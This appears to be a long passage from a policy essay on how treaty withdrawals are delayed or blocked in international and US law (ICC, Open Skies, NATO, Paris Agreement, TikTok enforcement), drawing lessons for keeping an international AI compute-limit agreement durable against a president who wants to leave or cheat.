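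A withdrawal that breaks domestic law may still take effect under international law. Helfer explains that a state can escape a treaty its officials approved improperly only if the violation was "manifest" to other states and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. That test is very hard to meet because governments have no general duty to keep track of one another's constitutional law, and Helfer argues that the same reasoning applies to withdrawals. If South Africa's government had defied the High Court, its membership in the International Criminal Court (ICC) would have ended in October 2017 under international law, while its domestic ICC statute stayed in force. Courts can also rule too late. The Philippines left the ICC in March 2019, and two years later its own Supreme Court dismissed challenges to the withdrawal as moot.

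A treaty can close this gap itself. Its exit clause could make a withdrawal notice valid only if it comes with proof that the national legislature has approved it. Other members could then reject a notice without that proof under the treaty's own terms, without interpreting anyone's constitution. The clause would also weaken the third argument in *Goldwater*, because a president using it would have to go to Congress first. Chinese negotiators could accept the requirement because it would barely limit their leaders' freedom. American negotiators would give up much more, although they might welcome a rule that bound their successors.

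### An election inside the notice period

A notice period can give voters the chance to stop a withdrawal. In November 2016 Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia for 22 years, gave notice that the country would leave the International Criminal Court. He lost an election three weeks later and left the country in January, after neighbouring states threatened to remove him by force. In February 2017 the new president, Adama Barrow, took back the notice, nine months before it would have taken effect.

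Hungary came much closer to leaving the International Criminal Court. Viktor Orbán announced its withdrawal in April 2025 while hosting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the Court wanted for alleged war crimes. The United Nations' *Hungary* (2025) dates the formal notice to 2 June 2025, with effect a year later. In April 2026 Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar, who had promised to stay in the Court. Parliament voted to stay by 133 to 37 in the last week of May, according to Associated Press' *Hungary’s parliament votes to remain a member of the International Criminal Court* (2026). The government took back the notice on 29 May, four days before it would have taken effect, according to the United Nations' *Hungary* (2026).

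Hungary's parliament passed a law on the withdrawal in the two months between Orbán's announcement and the notice, and that delay decided the outcome. Had Orbán sent the notice on the day he announced it, the one-year notice period would have ended in early April 2026, before the new government could act. Parliament was not going to stop Orbán, because his party controlled it, but passing the law delayed the notice long enough for voters to elect a government that stopped the withdrawal.

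The table compares these cases with others in which a vote or a court ruling came between notice and exit.

| Withdrawal | Notice | Exit due | What happened in between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, International Criminal Court | October 2016 | October 2017 | Court ruling, February 2017 | Notice taken back |
| The Gambia, International Criminal Court | November 2016 | November 2017 | New president, January 2017 | Notice taken back |
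| Britain, European Union | March 2017 | March 2019, later extended | Elections in June 2017 and December 2019 | Left in January 2020 |
| United States, Paris Agreement | November 2019 | November 2020 | Presidential election the day before the exit date | Left, then rejoined in February 2021 |
| Hungary, International Criminal Court | June 2025 | June 2026 | New government after the April 2026 election | Notice taken back |
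| United States, climate convention | February 2026 | February 2027 | Congressional elections, November 2026 | Exit still due |

An election's effect on a treaty withdrawal depends on whether it can replace the official who controls the notice. Hungary's parliamentary election changed its prime minister, while the American elections of November 2026 changed only Congress. Democrats made gains, but the exit date still stands, and Representative Yassamin Ansari expects that a return to climate leadership will require a Democratic administration in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

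The new government must also take office before the notice period ends. When Joe Biden took office, the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement had been in effect for eleven weeks. If the notice period had been three months longer, he could have cancelled the withdrawal on his first day, before it took effect.

With a one-year notice period, a new American president can cancel only a withdrawal that the previous one began in the last year of the term. A president determined to leave will therefore give notice early. Trump sent his second notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement a week after returning to office. The agreement's lock-in had prevented him from giving notice that early in his first term.

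An election may also confirm a withdrawal. Britain held two general elections after giving notice to leave the EU, and in the second, voters gave a large majority to a party that promised to complete the withdrawal. The chance to reconsider is still useful, because a government that has won an election on the question is less likely to be followed by one that wants to rejoin at once.

Cancelling a withdrawal notice would restore an AI agreement less fully than it restored Hungary's membership of the Court, which carried on as usual during Hungary's notice year. If the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave a compute limit, both it and China would probably start preparing at once for a forbidden training run, and would be much closer to one by the time a new president cancelled the notice. A ban on building data centres during the notice period would limit the damage.

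A government that expected to lose an election could also be tempted to break the agreement before it left power. Hungary failed in its duty to arrest Netanyahu while it was still a member of the International Criminal Court, and the judges could do little more than record the failure. A president who expected to lose the next election, and believed that AI would decide the country's future, might start prohibited training during the notice period so that the successor could not undo the result.

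Drafters could get some of the benefit of a longer notice period, without the longer wait, by requiring two notices. The first would start the one-year period, and the withdrawal would take effect only if the government in office in the final month confirmed it. Magyar's government, which had to rush a bill through parliament in three days to keep Hungary in the Court, could have stayed in by doing nothing under this rule. A government still in power at the end of the year could leave as easily as before, so the second notice would give it no new reason to cheat.

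## Laws that forbid or delay withdrawal: Open Skies, NATO and the limits of statutes

Most presidents who ended treaties alone did so while Congress was silent. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the executive branch to wait before leaving the Treaty on Open Skies, but President Trump left without waiting. A 2023 law bars presidents from leaving NATO without a vote in Congress, and no president has yet tried. Both laws were meant to restrict a president's power to give notice of withdrawal. Congress can also write a treaty's obligations into domestic law, which a notice of withdrawal does not repeal, but this protects the obligations only if someone enforces the law.

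### The waiting period for Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, let its members fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. It had 34 members in 2020, any of which could leave on six months' notice. When officials in the first Trump administration discussed leaving, the House of Representatives proposed barring the Defense Department from spending money on a withdrawal. The Justice Department objected, and Congress settled on a milder rule in section 1234 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020. It required the secretaries of state and defence to notify Congress at least 120 days before the United States gave notice to the other members, and to certify that leaving served national security and that they had consulted those members.

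The administration notified Congress and the other treaty members on the same day, 22 May 2020, and the United States left the treaty on 22 November. If the administration had obeyed section 1234, it could not have given the other members notice before 19 September, and the exit would have taken effect around 19 March 2021. By then Joe Biden had been president for two months and could have cancelled it. Some members of Congress protested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021), and two House committee chairmen called the withdrawal a "direct violation" of section 1234 in a letter that ASIL summarised.

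Congress took no formal action afterwards. *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Krepon and Koplow, 2020) describes a suggestion by the Canadian scholar Peter Jones that the other members could ignore the withdrawal until Biden took office and rescinded it. The other members did not do so. Biden told Russia in May 2021 that the United States would not rejoin, and Russia left that December.

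A US statutory waiting period lengthens only the notice that the United States must give. Under an AI agreement, China would get the extra warning without accepting any new duty, which might make an American promise more attractive to it. China would lose this benefit if presidents treated the law as void.

### The Justice Department's argument and the replies

Trump relied on advice from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding on itself. The office's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) treats carrying out treaties and communicating with foreign governments as powers of the president alone. Giving notice of withdrawal involves both, so, on this view, only the president may decide whether and when to do it, and a law that delays the notice takes away part of that decision.

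The opinion relies on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the 2015 ruling in which the Supreme Court struck down Congress's law on Jerusalem passports. The Court held that only the president can recognise foreign states and that Congress may not make the president contradict a decision on recognition. The office thought that leaving a treaty likewise requires the country to speak with one voice. It also knew of no treaty that had stayed in force because Congress wanted it and the president did not, and it took the novelty of section 1234 as a sign that the law was unconstitutional.

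The office had privately given similar advice in 1979, when senators considered a condition on an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union that would have let the president end the treaty only with the Senate's approval. The office advised that such a limit would be unconstitutional whether imposed by a Senate reservation or by a law passed by both houses. A president who follows that advice would also disregard limits that senators wrote into their consent to an AI treaty, although the mainstream legal view allows such limits.

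Critics reply that no court has held that Congress cannot legislate on treaty withdrawal, as the Congressional Research Service points out. They add that in *Zivotofsky* the Supreme Court declined to give the president exclusive control over diplomacy in general, and that making the president wait to send a message is different from making him contradict himself. Jack Goldsmith, who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, argues in *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?* (Executive Functions) that the opinion overlooks Congress's power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's other powers, including treaty-making. Congress also ordered withdrawals in 1798 and 1986, and presidents complied, which arguably implies that Congress can forbid withdrawal too.

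The argument from novelty seems the weakest part of the opinion, since Congress had rarely had a treaty worth fighting over.

In its opinion, the office also accepts that Congress may pass domestic laws that implement a treaty, add to it or even conflict with it. It objects only when Congress regulates the executive's dealings with other governments. A compute limit that binds American companies would therefore fall within the power the office concedes to Congress.

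### The ban on leaving NATO

Section 1250A of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 (22 U.S.C. § 1928f) forbids a president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress. It also bars spending on an unapproved withdrawal and requires the president to consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses and notify them at least 180 days before acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes it as apparently the first statute to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) notes that Congress had earlier barred spending on a NATO withdrawal in the same 2019 act that contained the Open Skies rule.

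The North Atlantic Treaty requires a departing member to give a year's notice to the United States government, which is the treaty's depositary. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator and now secretary of state, was one of the two lead sponsors of the US law restricting withdrawal from NATO.

A court would probably judge a withdrawal from NATO by Justice Jackson's test from *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. Under that test, it would fall in a different category from a withdrawal from the climate convention.

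| What Congress has done | President's power | Example among withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised or ordered the act | Greatest | Reagan ending two agreements with South Africa in 1986 |
| Nothing clear either way | Uncertain | Trump leaving the climate convention in 2026 |
| Forbidden the act | Least | A president leaving NATO without a vote |

When Congress has forbidden an act, the president can win in court only by showing that the Constitution gives the power to the president exclusively. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Zivotofsky* was apparently the first case in which the Supreme Court upheld a president who had defied Congress in this way. The government could also cite the Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity from prosecution, which treated the dismissal of some officials as an exclusive power, and revive the comparison in *Goldwater* between dismissing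 officials and ending treaties. Opponents of a withdrawal could answer that *Zivotofsky* concerned the recognition of foreign states, in which the Constitution gives Congress no part, while it gives the Senate a large part in making treaties.

Opponents would probably have the better argument. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* summarises a July 2026 discussion in which unnamed lawyers broadly agreed that the statute would leave a president's power to withdraw at its weakest. Some thought President Biden had also helped the opponents' case by signing the law without questioning its constitutionality. Goldsmith thinks it far from certain that the Supreme Court would accept the Justice Department's view, but he concluded in late 2024 that Trump would probably get away with leaving NATO because the courts might never rule on the question.

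### Who could take a withdrawal to court

Section 1250A provides the formal opposition from Congress that Justice Powell found missing in the Taiwan treaty case. Judges would therefore find it harder to dismiss the dispute as a political question, but standing is a bigger obstacle to a lawsuit.

The participants in the Brookings discussion looked for people who could show the personal injury needed to sue over a withdrawal from NATO. NATO directly employs some Americans whose jobs require citizenship of a member state, but there may be fewer than 100 of them, and NATO could let them stay by changing its staff rules. Old Dominion University and the city of Norfolk, in Virginia, appear to hold contracts with a NATO command. Defence contractors would have clear losses but little wish to sue the current administration. Smaller technology firms with NATO grants might be more willing.

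Congress would be a stronger plaintiff than individual members. One chamber could authorise a suit by simple resolution, and an appeals court has already let the House of Representatives sue over spending that it had not approved. The spending ban in section 1250A provides a basis for a similar argument. An early version of the law authorised suits on behalf of either chamber, but negotiators removed that clause to avoid losing the whole provision, according to the Brookings summary. *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*, a paper from the Polish research institute PISM, describes the protection as incomplete without the clause.

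Under another theory, 34 senators could sue together. That many can block a treaty, so they would argue that a withdrawal without a vote had cancelled their power to keep the country in. The argument conflicts with the statute, which lets simple majorities of both houses approve an exit.

A suit would have to be quick, because the best time for it is during the treaty's one-year notice period, when the dispute is ripe but the country has not yet left. Plaintiffs might ask only for a declaration that the notice was legally insufficient, directed at the State Department officials who keep the list of NATO's members, so that the case would not depend on whether a judge can give orders to a president.

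These difficulties suggest that if Congress bars withdrawal from an AI treaty, it should also authorise each chamber to sue in advance and send the case straight to an appeals court with a deadline. Courts can move fast when they must, as when the Supreme Court heard the challenge to the TikTok law on 10 January 2025 and decided it a week later. The treaty's notice period also has to leave time for a ruling, and Finke's four months would leave very little.

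The bar on withdrawal would also be easier to defend in court if the president could suspend the limits without Congress after a confirmed breach, perhaps for 60 days. The government could then no longer argue that Congress had left the country unable to react to a rival's secret training run. One participant at Brookings suggested that a power to suspend would, in general, strengthen such a bar.

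Foreign governments would still have to decide whether to accept an American withdrawal notice that broke American law. There is a partial precedent in the World Health Organization, which maintains that the United States has not validly left, because the American law on its membership allows withdrawal only if it pays its outstanding dues. An AI treaty's members would be in a similar position if the United States declared, when it joined, that it could leave only with Congress's approval. But China would be unlikely to keep to the treaty's limits while American courts considered whether the notice was lawful.

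### The threats of 2026

The law faced its first serious threat during the American war with Iran. On 1 April 2026, angry that European allies would not help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, Trump told Reuters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO (Council on Foreign Relations, *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?*, 2026). He did not give notice of withdrawal, but he claimed that he could leave without Congress, according to an opinion article reposted by Conservative Article Annals (2026).

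On 24 September Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act in the House. According to *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026), a president would have to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering a withdrawal and submit a report on the legal basis, reasons and expected consequences. Any step towards withdrawal would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill also provides for faster votes and faster judicial review, which section 1250A lacks. To become law, it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

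Senior officials told Raufoglu that the administration had no plans to abandon its allies. Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, in Florida on 25 November, and their joint statement announced no decision about American troops in Europe, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump*. The Polish president's office said that Trump reaffirmed NATO's mutual defence promise on 29 November. ERR's *Trump hoidus NATO kaitsekohustuse kinnitamisest* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked him on 2 December whether he would defend the allies under that promise, he talked instead about their defence spending. By early December the United States had not given notice of withdrawal from NATO.

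Section 1250A deserves little credit for keeping the United States in NATO. Trump also talked of leaving in his first term, before the law existed, and stayed. Many Republicans in Congress support the alliance, and American forces use European bases for operations in the Middle East. The law may have added to the trouble an exit would cause.

### An alliance can lose its substance without a notice

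A participant in the Brookings discussion said that allied governments worry less about a formal withdrawal than about an American government that makes NATO useless from inside. Such a government could leave important posts empty, block exercises and decisions, or obstruct a European response to a Russian attack. Section 1250A forbids a president to "suspend" the treaty, but a suspension is hard to prove because the treaty requires so little. Its mutual defence clause lets each member decide what action it considers necessary. The lawyers noted that an administration could obey a court order to stay in NATO and still get much of what it wanted.

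In May 2026 the Trump administration cancelled the deployment of a hypersonic missile unit and an armoured brigade, which left about 5,000 fewer troops in Europe, according to a Foreign Affairs essay that Fakti.bg's *Europes crumbling defenses* summarises. The Pentagon also sent allies a questionnaire that asked partly about their loyalty to Trump's policies. A 2025 law bars the administration from going below 76,000 troops in Europe unless it consults allies and Congress and takes steps to limit the risk, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon policy chief says NATO allies back Europe defence shift*. About 80,000 were there in September. Gândul's *De ce Pentagonul pune frână retragerii trupelor americane din Europa?* reported that the Pentagon was due to present a plan for reductions on 1 December and postponed it for the second time.

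The troop law is probably a better model for an AI agreement than the general ban on suspension, because it regulates something that anyone can count. A president who could not lawfully leave a compute limit could still weaken it by delaying inspectors' visas, leaving the licensing office without staff, or approving every exception that a developer requested. Congress could make this harder by writing numbers into the law, such as how many inspections are required each quarter, how many days an office has to admit an inspector, and the largest training run that any exception may allow. Violations would also be easier to challenge in court if the law set specific numbers.

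### Putting the obligations into domestic law

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 makes it a federal crime to produce, possess or use a chemical weapon, and it contains its own definitions. If a president withdrew from the convention, foreign inspectors would lose their right to visit American factories, but a company that made nerve gas would still be committing a crime unless Congress changed the law.

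The ozone provisions of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990, work the same way. They banned nearly all production of CFCs from 2000, and the ban would remain in force if the United States left the Montreal Protocol. Where the act and the protocol conflict, the stricter rule applies. Congress also told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its schedule if the protocol's members agreed on a faster one. The agency can therefore adopt tighter international limits without another vote in Congress, but loosening the act's limits would require one.

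Congress can also set a domestic limit before the United States joins a treaty. In December 2020 it passed a law to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, almost two years before the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on the same chemicals. Joining the amendment therefore changed little for American companies, which may have made it easier to approve.

The Congressional Research Service expects the many statutes about NATO to stay in force after a withdrawal, since only Congress can repeal a law. It also cites the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which Congress passed after Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan. The act provides that the United States will supply Taiwan with the arms it needs to defend itself. It does not commit the United States to fight for Taiwan, as the treaty arguably did, but it has preserved part of the relationship under every president since.

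Congress should not rely on a treaty for its authority to pass an AI act that, unlike the trade pact's statute, is meant to outlast the treaty. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain. A law that rested only on a treaty might lose its constitutional basis when the treaty ended. Congress's power over commerce should be enough to regulate companies that build data centres and sell AI services across the country.

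The limit would also have to change as technology did. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members were not law that American courts could enforce, partly because treating them as law might have meant that Congress had handed lawmaking to an international body. For AI, Congress could direct an American agency to lower the limit whenever the members of an AI agreement agreed to do so, and keep for itself the power to raise it.

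### When a president does not enforce the law

A statute that outlasts a treaty still depends on someone to enforce it. The TikTok law of April 2024 gave the app's Chinese owner until 19 January 2025 to sell it. After that, American companies that distributed or hosted the app risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The app had about 170 million American users, so the penalties could in theory have reached about $850 billion. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the president certified that a sale was under way.

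On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the government not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he renewed the order several times through 2025. Apple and Google had removed TikTok from their app stores in January, but restored it in February after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them that they would not face penalties. In letters that became public in July, she permanently gave up the government's claims against the companies. A joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business in January 2026, a year after the law's deadline.

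The law carried enormous penalties, had passed Congress with large majorities and had been upheld unanimously by the Supreme Court, but this mattered little because only the attorney general could bring a case. Courts would have been little help, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and ruled in 2023 that states had no standing to demand more immigration arrests. No court has tested whether a later administration could still sue companies that relied on Bondi's letters, so developers given similar letters about a compute limit might well judge the risk worth taking.

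A president may also declare a statute void. In April 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to preserve their official papers, was unconstitutional. Point of Order's *OLC’s Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026) contrasts Congress's muted reaction with the hearings and bipartisan bills that followed a much smaller change in 2002. In this case a court did step in. Judge Bates ordered White House staff in May to comply with the act, though the order did not directly bind the president or vice president, according to *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026) from The Standing, an anonymous site that tracks alleged abuses of power.

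### Enforcers whom a president does not command

Congress could assign enforcement of a compute limit to an independent agency whose members a president may dismiss only for misconduct. This safeguard has weakened since 2020, as the Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with presidents who wanted to dismiss the heads of such agencies. In 2025 it let Trump remove members of two boards while their lawsuits continued.

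States are harder for a president to control. Congress cannot force state officials to carry out federal law, but it can allow them to, and it already lets state attorneys general sue over breaches of federal health privacy rules. An AI act could let any state sue a developer for exceeding the limit. Some states would have little interest in suing, because data centres bring them investment and tax revenue, but one willing state with a real injury would be enough. The act should also declare that states may keep their own limits. Otherwise a president who had withdrawn from the agreement could argue that a state's limit interfered with foreign policy, as the Justice Department has argued against state climate laws.

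Private lawsuits may be the most durable method. The Clean Air Act already lets citizens sue polluters, as well as the Environmental Protection Agency when it fails to carry out a definite duty. Under a compute limit, the natural plaintiff would be a competitor. A developer that kept to the limit and lost customers to one that did not could show a financial loss, which courts readily accept as an injury. If the law setting the limit let such companies recover several times their losses, an illegal training run could become a bad investment even under a friendly president, because a president can pardon federal crimes but not a debt that one company owes another.

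Plaintiffs would need evidence, however, and a hidden training run leaves little of it in public. The act could require large data centres to hire outside auditors and publish their total computing use, and could protect and reward employees who report violations. Private suits would also work only if developers opposed one another's cheating, since none would sue if every large company wanted to exceed the limit.

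The government's own computers would be the largest remaining gap. A president who wanted to race could move the training into a secret military programme, and states and competitors would probably not learn of it. Even if they did and sued, the government could ask the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. Congress would have to rely on its control of money and forbid any department to spend funds on training above the limit. It would also have to give a few of its own members and staff access to the records of classified data centres. Officials who spent money against such a ban would risk prosecution under a later president, unless the president who gave the order had pardoned them.
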